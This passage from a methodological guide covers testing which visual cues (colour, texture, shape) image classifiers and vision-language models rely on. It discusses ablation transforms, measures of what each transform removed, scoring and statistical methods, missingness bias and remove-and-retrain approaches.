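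Before adding noise, the researchers converted the photographs to grayscale, because it is unclear how to define this kind of noise for colour images, and reduced their contrast to 20% so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white. Most of the networks were trained on full-contrast colour photographs, so these changes alone might have ruined their performance.

Subramanian and colleagues tested 88 networks on colour, gray and low-contrast gray images without noise. They dropped twelve that scored below 50% on the low-contrast images, because these were already under the threshold before any noise was added. Accuracy changed very little across the three image types for the other 76. The main results therefore come from networks that were accurate on low-contrast gray images, and may not hold for others.

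Even those 76 depended on a routine step that adjusts pixel values to match the average and spread of the training images. When the researchers skipped it, only 20 of the networks scored above 50% without noise. A tester who forgot this step could mistake the resulting drop in accuracy for reliance on colour or contrast.

Masking and filtering also test different things, and only filtering is a form of cue ablation. Filtering out a frequency band tests whether the remaining frequencies are enough for recognition, while masking tests whether a viewer can ignore noise added to the band. A network might do well without the highest frequencies and still fail when noise is added to them. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the two methods give different results in people.

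### Breaking up shape

To disrupt shape, testers usually cut the image into a grid of square patches. *Patch shuffling* puts the patches back in random order, so a dog's head may end up anywhere in the image. *Patch rotation* turns each patch in place, so the head stays above the legs but contours no longer meet at the patch borders.

The grid size determines which kind of shape patch shuffling removes. On a 224-pixel image, a 3-by-3 grid gives patches about 75 pixels wide. If a dog fills the picture, one patch may hold most of its face, so shuffling destroys the overall arrangement but leaves many of the parts whole. A 6-by-6 grid gives patches about 37 pixels wide, which cut through the eyes, ears and muzzle. Burgert and colleagues therefore used the 3-by-3 grid to remove global shape and the 6-by-6 grid to remove local shape. The finer grid also removes global shape, so a larger drop in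 performance with it does not isolate the effect of local shape.

Shuffling an image's patches has side effects that grow with the number of patches. It creates straight, artificial edges along the grid lines wherever neighboring patches do not match, and a 3-by-3 grid has four internal lines while a 6-by-6 grid has ten. Shuffling also moves pieces of background into the middle of the object. As a control, Burgert and colleagues drew only the false borders over intact pictures, which lowered accuracy, but by less than full shuffling did. Rotation can change a texture that has a direction. For example, a quarter turn makes the horizontal grain of a plank vertical.

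Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced shuffling with *grid distortion* in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. Grid distortion shifts the points of a regular grid by random amounts and stretches the image smoothly between them. This creates no seams and keeps neighbouring parts next to each other, but it makes the texture coarser in some places and finer in others.

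Removing shape while keeping texture is harder than the reverse. A tester can paint an elephant a uniform gray and keep its outline, but a patch of elephant skin has a border, which is itself a shape. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, met this problem with artificial images in which squares contained stripes and circles contained dots. Kayyam only had to neutralise the texture inside the figures for the shape-only test, but had to cover the entire image with stripes or dots for the texture-only test, since any smaller area would have had an outline.

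Filling the frame with texture is difficult with photographs, because a picture of an elephant rarely contains enough flat skin, and it also removes the background. Shuffling patches of the image is a compromise, and it works only if the patches are larger than the repeating elements of the texture but smaller than the parts of the object. Fine fur meets this condition, but a giraffe's coat may not, because its markings can be as large as its ears, and patches small enough to break up the ears would also break up the markings.

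### Four measures of what changed

Testers should measure what a transformation did, because its name may be wrong. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that its LowBandNoise function, which was meant to add low-frequency noise to images, added high-frequency noise instead, and HighBandNoise did the reverse. This happened because one step of the program placed low frequencies at the corners of the data and another placed them in the centre. The mistake did not spoil the analysis, which relied on the measured change in each image's frequencies and not on the functions' names.

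Burgert and colleagues used four measures, two for texture and two for shape. Each compares a gray version of the original image, x, with its transformed version, x′.

*Local variance* (LV) measures how much brightness varies within small areas. The computer divides the image into windows of 11 by 11 pixels, calculates the variance in each one and takes the average, V. The score is

LV = min(1, V(x′) / V(x))

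*High-frequency energy* (HFE) uses the Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different frequencies. Let H be the share of the image's total energy in waves with more than 11 cycles across the image, which in a 224-pixel picture means patterns that repeat in less than about 20 pixels. The score is

HFE = min(1, H(x′) / H(x))

The two shape measures use gradients, the rates at which brightness changes from pixel to pixel horizontally (g_x) and vertically (g_y). *Edge similarity* (ESSIM) turns each image into a map of edge strength, √(g_x² + g_y²). It then compares the two maps with SSIM, a standard index of how similar small areas in the same position are in average, contrast and pattern.

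*Gradient correlation* (GC) compares the gradients themselves:

GC = ½ [corr(g_x, g_x′) + corr(g_y, g_y′)]

It equals 1 if every edge keeps its position, direction and relative strength, and is near 0 if the edges in the two images are unrelated.

For both pairs of measures, a score of 1 means the transformation left the property unchanged. The table gives average scores for 800 ImageNet photographs. Each combined score is the plain average of the two scores beside it.

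| Transformation | LV | HFE | Combined texture | ESSIM | GC | Combined shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.521 | 0.737 | 0.855 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.349 | 0.744 | 0.579 | 0.662 |
| Median filter | 0.399 | 0.316 | 0.357 | 0.584 | 0.429 | 0.506 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 by 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 | 0.176 |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 | 0.293 |

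The bilateral filter was the most selective of the three smoothing methods. It removed 0.43 points of shape for every point of texture, compared with 0.52 for Gaussian blur and 0.77 for the median filter. Gaussian blur and the median filter removed almost the same amount of texture, but blur kept more shape, despite the median filter's reputation for preserving edges. All three windows were 11 pixels wide, but Gaussian blur with σ = 2 gives most of its weight to the middle pixels, while the median filter treats the whole window equally.

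Variance and high-frequency energy come from edges as well as texture, so softening an outline lowers the texture score even if the surface pattern is unchanged. Because all four measures use gray images, they also cannot detect the loss of an edge between two equally bright colours, such as the edge of the red berry against a green leaf. When Jiang and colleagues applied the measures to grayscale conversion, every score was at least 0.994, but this does not show that conversion preserves all edges.

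The cap at 1 also hides any energy that shuffling adds. Shuffling creates new edges at the patch borders, which add variance and high-frequency energy, but the score stays at 1 even if they raise the ratio to 1.3. A transformation could destroy a tenth of the original texture, add an equal amount of energy through new edges, and still score 1. The average texture scores of 1.000 for shuffling and rotation therefore show that high-frequency energy did not fall in practically any photograph, but not how much the new edges added or whether the original texture survived. Reporting the ratio without the cap would reveal the added energy, and measuring only the interior of each patch would exclude the new edges.

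The shape measures compare pixels in the same position, so scores fall when content moves as well as when it is damaged. Jiang and colleagues shifted an image sideways by five pixels, which reduced its shape scores substantially but left the object perfectly recognisable. Shuffling patches has the same effect. A 3-by-3 shuffle would probably score very low even though many parts of the object remain whole, because on average only one of the nine patches stays where it was. The measures can confirm that shuffling disturbed the layout of edges, but not whether it removed global or local shape.

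### Unequal doses

The bilateral filter leaves 52% of the measured texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves 18% of the measured shape. Comparing the drops under the two transformations therefore doesn't by itself show whether a model relies more on texture or on shape. A larger drop under shuffling could mean that the model depends more on shape, or that shuffling removed more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture.

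Adjusting the settings until both scores are 50% would not solve the problem, because the scores have different units. Losing half of an image's high-frequency energy and losing half of its gradient correlation need not harm recognition equally, as the five-pixel shift shows.

Jiang and colleagues proposed a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index, which estimates how much harder a transformation makes it to tell the classes apart. They described every image with a fixed set of features based on its patterns at different scales and positions, without using a neural network. From the original images, they then calculated the combinations of features that best separated 16 classes. Within that space, they compared the spread between the class averages, S_B, with the spread of the images within each class, S_W:

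J = S_B / S_W and SDI = 1 − J(transformed) / J(original)

An SDI of 0 means the classes are as far apart as before, and a higher value means they overlap more. The researchers applied Gaussian blur and grid distortion at many strengths and compared the models' accuracy at settings with similar SDI values. At similar SDI values, blur reduced accuracy more than distortion did in all five CNNs they tested, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues had found.

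Matching the damage is a sensible aim, but this index may count changes that remove nothing useful for recognition as damage. Jiang and colleagues fitted the space to 800 images, using up to 512 combined features, and measured the original separation on those same images. With so many features and so few images, such a method can separate the classes partly by accidental details of those photographs, and almost any change to the images would then reduce J. Calculating the space from one set of photographs and measuring SDI on another would help. The index also depends on the chosen features, and a model may use others. Finally, the study used different transformations from Burgert and colleagues', so the matching may not be the only reason for the reversed result.

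Comparing two models under the same transformation avoids much of this difficulty. If both receive identical images, any difference between their drops in performance cannot come from how strongly the images were altered. Comparisons between cues still need a common scale.

### Choosing a strength

A single setting can mislead, so testers should try a range of strengths and plot the results. When checking their transformations, Burgert and colleagues varied Gaussian blur from σ = 0.66 with a 5-pixel window to σ = 2.33 with a 15-pixel window, and varied the other smoothing filters similarly. The bilateral filter consistently kept the most edge structure for the texture it removed. Plotting a model's accuracy over such a range can show whether it starts to drop as soon as the texture weakens or only after the outlines have begun to fade.

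The horizontal axis should show a measured quantity, such as HFE, as well as the filter setting, because a higher setting can remove less detail, as in the example of the hazy but crisper picture. The effect of a setting also depends on image size. If a tester blurs a photograph 1,000 pixels wide with σ = 2 and the model's software then shrinks it to 224, the blur is equivalent to a σ of only 0.45 in the image the model receives. Applying the filter after resizing is safer.

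Paris and colleagues recommend no particular setting for removing texture, but they describe subtracting the filtered image from the original to see what the filter removed. If the difference contains only texture, such as fur or brickwork, the filter worked as intended. If it contains the animal's outline, the setting is too strong or the filter is unsuitable.

The next step is to check whether people can still recognise the objects. If they cannot, the image may no longer contain enough evidence for any viewer, and a model's failure is weak evidence about which cue it relies on. Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people on their transformed images. Each person saw only one version of a photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled dog from having seen the intact picture. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, then chose one of 16 categories or a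 button marked "not clear". They kept 98% of their original accuracy with the bilateral filter and 76% with the 6-by-6 shuffle, which further suggests that the two transformations were not equally strong.

Viewing time affects how much a check with human viewers can reveal. At 200 milliseconds, human vision acts as a low-pass filter. Wolff and colleagues calculated that, for images of the size used in the model-vs-human experiments, this filter resembles Gaussian blur with σ of about 2.5 pixels. People who see a picture so briefly may not notice mild blur, because it removes detail they would have missed anyway. They can therefore recognise the object even if the image has lost evidence a model could use. Giving people unlimited time makes the check more sensitive to the loss of fine detail.

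Some classes, such as stone walls, woven fabrics and fields in satellite photographs, have no useful shape and are recognisable mainly by their surface. Any setting strong enough to remove the texture will also stop people from recognising them. The tester should report these classes separately and use the weaker end of the range for them, where people still succeed.

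## Measuring the effect of removing a cue

The tester runs the model on the original and ablated images, then computes a score from the two sets of answers. Different scoring methods can disagree about which model depends more on the cue, even when applied to the same answers.

### Correcting for guessing

The plain version of relative accuracy is a ratio:

R = A_ablated / A_original

A model that scores 0.90 on colour photographs and 0.60 on gray ones has a ratio of 0.67, so it appears to have kept two thirds of its ability. But if the task has only two classes, flipping a coin would score 0.50. Burgert and colleagues give a second version that subtracts the guessing level:

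R_corrected = (A_ablated − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

With C classes, A_chance is 1/C. A score of 1 means that removing the cue did not change accuracy, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing without it. The two-class model scores (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.25.

Suppose a ten-class model's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Its plain ratio is 0.56 and its corrected score is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50. The two-class model looks less dependent on colour than this one by the plain ratio (0.67 against 0.56), but much more dependent by the corrected score (0.25 against 0.50). The correction is essential for comparing tasks with different numbers of classes. It matters less when all models are evaluated on the same test and stay far above the guessing level.

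With C classes, 1/C is too low a baseline if some classes are more common than others. If 70% of a set of scans show healthy tissue, a model can reach 70% accuracy by always answering "healthy". This is why the baseline for the colour probes in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* was about 14% rather than 10%. Alternatively, calculating accuracy separately for each class and averaging the results brings the score for a constant answer back to 1/C.

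Vision-language models can answer some questions without the image, so *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) uses the model's accuracy without an image as the baseline instead of chance. It divides the drop in accuracy by the *visual gain*, which is the original accuracy minus the no-image accuracy. The result equals one minus the corrected score, with no-image accuracy in place of chance.

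On MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 31.5% with the original images and 24.4% with none. The most harmful of 133 image changes lowered its score by 7.4 points, to 24.1%. The ratio of the altered score to the original is 0.77. Subtracting the 10% guessing level from both scores first gives 0.66, and subtracting the no-image score instead gives −0.04. Only the last figure shows that the model did no better with the altered images than with none. The original images added just 7.1 points on 532 questions, so one answer changes that figure by almost 0.03. Any corrected score becomes unstable when the original accuracy is close to the baseline.

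### What counts as a right answer

An ImageNet classifier has separate outputs for many breeds of dog, so a test with 16 broad categories needs a rule for combining them. Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of the classes in each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total passed 0.5. If an ablated photograph of a dog gets 0.45 for "dog" and much less for every other category, this rule counts the answer as an error, while taking the top category would count it as correct.

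They compared the two rules on three networks: ResNet-50 with basic training, ResNet-50 with modern training, and ConvNeXtV2. ResNet-50 is a widely used CNN, and ConvNeXtV2 is a newer one. The table gives relative accuracy.

| Model | Local shape removed, 0.5 rule | Local shape removed, top category | Texture removed, 0.5 rule | Texture removed, top category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.276 | 0.361 | 0.795 | 0.840 |
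| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.618 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.647 | 0.748 | 0.925 | 0.956 |

The standard ResNet-50's accuracy on the original images barely depends on the rule (0.954 against 0.962). The threshold matters mostly for ablated images, where the network is less confident, so the 0.5 rule does not separate lost confidence from wrong answers. The order of the models and of the cues stays the same, which supports the researchers' view that their main conclusions do not depend on the rule. The sizes of the differences depend more on the rule. On local shape, for example, ConvNeXtV2's lead over the modern ResNet-50 grows from 0.029 to 0.083.

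The threshold also makes 1/C the wrong guessing level. A network that assigns equal probability to all 16 categories never reaches 0.5 for any of them, so it scores zero rather than 1/16.

### When accuracy hides an effect

Accuracy can stay level while many answers change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort each pair of answers to the original and altered image into one of five groups. Let h be the share that go from right to wrong, r the share that go from wrong to right, and w the share that go from one wrong answer to another. The other two groups are pairs that stay right and pairs that repeat the same wrong answer. Then

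fall in accuracy = h − r

share of predictions that flip = h + r + w

Predictions that flip from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the change in accuracy, but both count toward the share of predictions changed. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*. They tested a classifier that classifies a picture by reading the weights of a small network that stores it, and they altered those weights without changing the stored picture. One alteration changed 7.3% of 10,000 predictions but hardly affected accuracy. A stronger one changed 22.0% of the predictions, but accuracy fell only from 57.8% to 54.4%.

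The flip rate can miss an effect too, because a prediction is less likely to flip when the chosen class started far ahead. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that when language models were given slightly altered French text, the answers that went from right to wrong were mostly ones where the top two options had started with similar probabilities. A test set of easy photographs can therefore produce few flips even if the cue contributes a lot. Lost confidence matters when a system passes uncertain cases to a person, because an answer can stay correct but fall below the cutoff for acceptance.

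Wang and Lu use Δ, the change in the predicted class's logit. It detects such losses, but it can also be large when the predicted class's probability hasn't changed. If grayscale had also lowered the "blue jay" logit in the earlier example by 2, Δ would still be 2, but the probability of "cardinal" would stay at 95%. Measuring the change in the gap between the top two logits avoids this problem. Logits also have different scales in different models, so a Δ of 2 may be large for one network and small for another. Wang and Lu keep only the images where Δ passes a threshold, which suits their study of how a cue's influence spreads through a network, but an average over those images would overstate the cue's effect on the whole test set.

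Models that answer in words may decline to answer. When Vohra and colleagues recoloured chest X-rays, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 54% in gray to between 32% and 41% under the coloured maps. They counted abstentions as errors, and most of the fall came from abstentions, which rose from 8% of responses to between 27% and 38%. A report should count abstentions and wrong answers separately, because a doctor using the system would want to know whether it gave a wrong diagnosis or none.

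The flip rate can also rank models in the wrong order when they choose partly at random. Vohra and colleagues measured disagreement among a model's answers by their entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree. Across the six colour maps, Qwen's answers had the highest entropy (0.431), followed by those of Gemini (0.299), Claude (0.257) and GPT (0.151). They then used all three answers from each map and subtracted the average entropy within a single map from the total. The remainder, called mutual information, is the part of the variation that the map explains. After correction for the value expected by chance, it was highest for Claude (0.146), followed by Qwen (0.040), GPT (0.035) and Gemini (0.019). Claude moved ahead of Qwen because its answers were nearly fixed within each map but differed between maps, while Qwen often changed its answer under the same map.

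### Results at each strength

Testing a range of strengths can also reveal differences between models that testing one strength would miss. Burgert and colleagues shuffled patches on grids of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8. On these grids, in that order, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.921, 0.548 and 0.069, and ConvNeXtV2 scored 0.983, 0.859 and 0.347. The gap between the models was 6 points on the 2 by 2 grid and 31 points on the 4 by 4 grid.

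Accuracy curves can also cross, so the ranking of two groups of models can depend on the strength of the ablation. In the same study, networks trained from scratch on small datasets did worse under light shuffling than networks first trained on ImageNet, but in several cases they did better under heavy shuffling. Jiang and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared blur with grid distortion. At one representative setting of each, EfficientNet, a compact CNN, kept 75.5% of its accuracy under blur and 72.7% under distortion, which suggests that it relied more on shape. Over the whole range of settings that did similar damage by Jiang and colleagues' index, it kept less under blur than under distortion.

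A curve of a model's score against the strength of the change is more informative than results labelled "low" and "high" severity. On a general set of picture questions, Saxena and colleagues found that low-severity glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, lowered vision-language models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while high-severity darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Grayscale is usually tested as either on or off, but a tester can get a curve for colour by blending increasing proportions of the gray image into the original.

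### Results for each class

An average over classes may hide a group of classes that depends on a different cue. Burgert and colleagues calculated relative accuracy separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The mean was 0.62 with texture removed and 0.24 with local shape removed. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88.0% of classes and more than colour in 94.2%, while texture mattered more than colour in 77.6%. These comparisons are still limited because the cues may not have been removed to the same degree, but they show that the overall pattern was not produced by a few unusual classes.

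Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, guacamole, stone wall, spider's web and zebra, all of which have a distinctive surface or repeating pattern. The list also includes "Appenzeller", which the paper describes as a cheese, although the ImageNet class is a breed of dog. Texture was unusually important for the Chesapeake Bay retriever, sidewinder rattlesnake, stingray, alligator, bath towel and bolete mushroom. The outliers for colour were sunglasses, tank suits, ladles, coffeepots, chains and gongs. These are harder to explain, since several come in many colours.

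Some outliers may be due to chance. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. If a model gets 30 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that class runs from about 46% to 72%, and with 1,000 classes, some will look extreme by chance alone. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared two networks on images of digestive diseases, also had 50 test images per class and concluded that this was too few to detect or rule out differences within a class. A tester who finds a surprising class should collect more photographs of it before trying to explain the result.

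The score depends partly on the classes used. After texture removal, the standard ResNet-50 kept 0.795 of its accuracy on the 16 broad categories, compared with a mean of 0.62 over the 1,000 classes. A blurred retriever may still be recognisable as a dog but not as a Chesapeake Bay retriever. The photographs also differed, and for the 16 categories the researchers mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence.

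### Pairing and uncertainty

Because the model processes both versions of every photograph, the tester can compare its answers in pairs. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 90% to 87%, with 60 answers going from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of images, the 95% interval for the drop would be about 0.2 to 5.8 points. Pairing narrows it to about 1.2 to 4.9 points because differences in difficulty between images no longer add noise.

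McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed between right and wrong. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional wording affects language models' reasoning, gives the statistic as

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

where a is the number of answers that the change broke and b is the number it fixed. In the example, this is 30² / 90 = 10, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in 500 tests. The test only asks whether one direction was more common than the other. If an ablation broke 60 answers and fixed 60, the statistic would be zero, even though the cue had affected 120 images.

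A *paired bootstrap* gives an interval for almost any score, including relative accuracy. It draws images at random, with replacement, to make a set as large as the original, then recalculates the score using both versions of each image. This is repeated thousands of times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) used this method and McNemar's test to study what happens when a medical exam question loses its real picture. Questions that share an image must stay together in each draw. In one test, Vohra and colleagues had 50 questions about 16 medical images, so they resampled the images. Treating the questions as independent could have made the interval too narrow.

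These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of images and leave out variation between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) estimated that the true error rate varies between repeated training runs on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a standard deviation of only about 0.03%. It found more variation on test images that differed systematically from the training images, as ablated images do. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) likewise found that models trained identically except for the random seed can vary on such stress tests. A claim about an architecture or training method therefore needs several trained copies, although one is enough to test a particular model that someone plans to use. Burgert and colleagues downloaded all but one of the networks in their main comparison already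 trained, so those results do not show how much another training run would have changed the scores.

Results from human viewers can also serve as a baseline for the model's score. If a model keeps 76% of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 shuffle, as people did, there is no evidence that it depends unusually on local shape. The comparison is fair only if people and the model face similar rules. People could decline to answer by pressing the "not clear" button, an option the model lacks when it is scored on its top category.

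Cohen's d can distort this comparison. Burgert and colleagues report this statistic, which divides the average difference in relative accuracy between people and the standard ResNet-50 by how much that difference varied, here across only four pairs of results. Cohen's d was 39.8 for texture and 24.1 for local shape, although the average difference was 0.18 for texture and 0.49 for local shape. Texture had the larger d because its difference varied less.

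### What a report must state

Small omissions can prevent others from repeating a test. Wei and colleagues did not keep the random seeds for their image corruptions, so nobody can regenerate the exact images. Burgert and colleagues report 0.276 as relative accuracy in one table and as accuracy in two others. If it is relative accuracy, the network was right on about 26% of the shuffled images. They also give the width of the bilateral filter as 11 pixels when measuring its effect on images and 12 when testing people and models.

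A report should include:

- The exact model version and the steps that prepare images for it, such as resizing and adjusting pixel values. For a model that answers in words, the report also needs the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of repeats.
- The list of test images, how the tester chose them, and the number in each class.
- The code and settings for the ablation, whether it came before or after resizing, and the random seeds. The altered images themselves are better still.
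- The rule for counting an answer as correct, the treatment of abstentions, and the guessing level.
- Accuracy on the original and ablated images, as well as any ratio, at every strength tested.
- The number of answers that changed in each direction, the confidence intervals with the unit of resampling, and the number of training runs.
- The model's answer to every image, ideally with its class scores. Vohra and colleagues released all 20,880 answers from their study, so a reader who prefers a different score can calculate it without running the models again.

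## Separating reliance on a cue from trouble with unfamiliar images

When removing a cue lowers a model's accuracy, the drop can have two causes. The model may have needed the cue, or it may do badly on any image that looks unlike its training data. Nearly every cue ablation creates a *distribution shift*, which is a difference between the training images and the test images. Suppose a bird classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% in grayscale. If its training images were all in colour, some or all of the 30-point drop could come from gray photographs being unfamiliar, and the classifier may depend on colour much less than the drop suggests.

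This objection applies to some of the best-known tests. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) showed people and four CNNs 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, all of which the four networks classified correctly. They also showed them the same objects in gray, as black silhouettes and as outlines from an edge detector. The networks did about as well in gray as in colour. They did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even larger on the outlines, as one would expect if they relied on texture. But the researchers pointed out that CNNs tend to cope badly with large changes in the kind of image, and these networks had trained on photographs, not sketches. The researchers therefore used cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

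### Missingness bias

*Missingness bias* is error caused by the unnatural look of an image with something removed, rather than by the loss of what was there. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied it by dividing ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacking out more and more of them. Given a photograph of a flatworm with random patches blacked out, a ResNet-50 answered "crossword puzzle", which a picture covered in black squares resembles. The network was also wrong when the researchers blacked out the patches that mattered most to its prediction and when they blacked out those that mattered least, answering "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

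Across the test set, when a quarter of each image was blacked out, most of the ResNet-50's new answers already had little to do with its original ones. With half of each image blacked out, its answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

This bias can hide the difference between important and unimportant regions. Jain and colleagues ranked the regions of each image by importance in four ways, one of them random, and removed the top-ranked regions first. The ResNet-50's predictions flipped at about the same rate under all four rankings, so the test could not distinguish an informed ranking from a random one.

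With a vision transformer, a tester can leave patches out of the input instead of blacking them out. This works because each patch is tagged with its position, whereas a CNN requires a complete grid of pixels. When Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a small vision transformer, its prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and removing the regions ranked highest for that model now changed more predictions than removing random ones.

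Leaving out patches works only for cues confined to part of the image, such as a caption or the metal token on an X-ray. Colour and texture are spread across the whole image, so a tester cannot remove them this way.

### Measuring and correcting the bias

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after ablation. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another:

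D = Σ_k p′_k · log(p′_k / p_k)

Here p_k is the share of original images that the model assigns to class k, and p′_k is the same share for the ablated images. If a model answers "cardinal" and "blue jay" equally often both before and after ablation, D is 0. With natural logarithms, D is 0.13 if the split changes to 25% and 75%, and 0.69 if every answer becomes "blue jay".

The measure suits random removal, which should not favour any class. Sridhar and colleagues give every patch the same chance of being removed. When a tester removes a chosen cue, a high D can also come from reliance on that cue. For example, if a model relies on red to recognise cardinals, grayscale conversion will change its "cardinal" answers to "blue jay". D can also miss errors because it compares only totals. If half of the cardinals become blue jays and half of the blue jays become cardinals, D stays at 0. D is therefore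 most useful for checking how the model responds to the removal method itself, on images where the method has removed something irrelevant.

Sridhar and colleagues show why the bias matters in medicine. Their vision transformer detected a tumour on a brain scan but classified the scan as healthy after they blacked out irrelevant patches, even though the tumour was still visible.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its logits. For an ablated image with logits z, it calculates Wz + b. The researchers fitted the matrix W and vector b so that the adjusted predictions match the model's own predictions on the intact images as closely as possible. With four classes, that is only 20 numbers to fit. The fitting problem is convex, so standard optimisation methods will not stop at a solution that is only locally best. Because the bias depends on how much of the image is missing,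 they fitted a separate correction for each proportion of missing patches.

The table shows the average divergence on three sets of medical images. Lower is better.

| Images | No correction | Patches filled with average colour | Patches masked from attention | Model fine-tuned on ablated images | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
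| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |

MCal reduced the divergence by a factor of 16 to 44. Fine-tuning the whole model did better than MCal on brain scans but worse on the other two sets. Using average colour instead of black made the bias worse in two of the three cases. Masking patches from the transformer's attention, which resembles leaving them out, reduced the bias only slightly on two sets and increased it on brain scans. Jain and colleagues' success with ImageNet photographs may therefore not carry over to medical images.

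MCal's advantage over fine-tuning depends partly on having many separate corrections. A single correction for all proportions usually did worse than fine-tuning. The method also needs the model's logits, which some commercial systems do not provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain just over a million numbers.

In a cue-ablation test, MCal can also erase the effect the tester wants to measure. Suppose a model adds 3 to the "cardinal" logit whenever a bird is red. A cardinal gets 5 for "cardinal" and 4 for "blue jay" in colour, but 2 and 4 in gray, so the model gives the wrong answer because it relied on red. An MCal correction fitted to gray images could add 3 to every "cardinal" logit, which would remove the error. When the cue occupies a specific part of the image, a tester can avoid this by fitting the correction to images with irrelevant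 patches removed, then applying it to the images without the cue.

### Retraining on ablated images

Another way to deal with unfamiliarity is to remove the cue from the training images too, and train a new model on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) designed a version of this called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to judge methods that rank pixels by importance. In both the training and test images, they replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch and measured how far accuracy fell. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

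The random control shows how much retraining can matter. A ResNet-50 scored 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were replaced at random, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the evidence needed for the task, although the original network could not use it.

Stylized-ImageNet is closer to cue ablation. Geirhos and colleagues made it by using style transfer to replace the texture of each ImageNet photograph with the style of a painting picked at random from 79,434. The object's overall shape mostly survived, but its texture no longer indicated its class. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the right class was among the model's five highest-scoring classes.

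| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylised images | Trained and tested on stylised images | Trained on stylised images, tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The ResNet-50 lost 76.5 points on the stylised images, and retraining recovered 62.6 of them. Retraining made the images familiar, but it also taught the network to use shape. On cue-conflict images, the share of its decisions that followed shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%. The 62.6 points recovered and the 13.9 still lost therefore don't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of reliance on texture. The original network could have scored 16.4% because it depended almost entirely on texture, or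 because the painted surfaces disrupted its use of shape, and retraining could have raised the score to 79.0% in either case.

The BagNets help check that the ablation worked. These networks combine evidence from small patches, at most 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, so they can use texture but not the overall shape of a large object. BagNet-9 scored 70.0% on photographs but 10.0% on stylised images, even when trained on stylised images. Stylisation had therefore removed most of the information that the network could use from small patches.

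The last column shows that testing a model on a different kind of image from those it was trained on does not always lower accuracy. The ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images did slightly better on ordinary photographs than on new stylised images. This may be because the paintings were so varied that the model could also handle ordinary textures, and because photographs are easier to recognise.

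### What retraining no longer measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one they set out to study. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* explains that accuracy after retraining depends on what information about the class remains in the altered images. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of a guide to the key features of a dataset than to a particular model.

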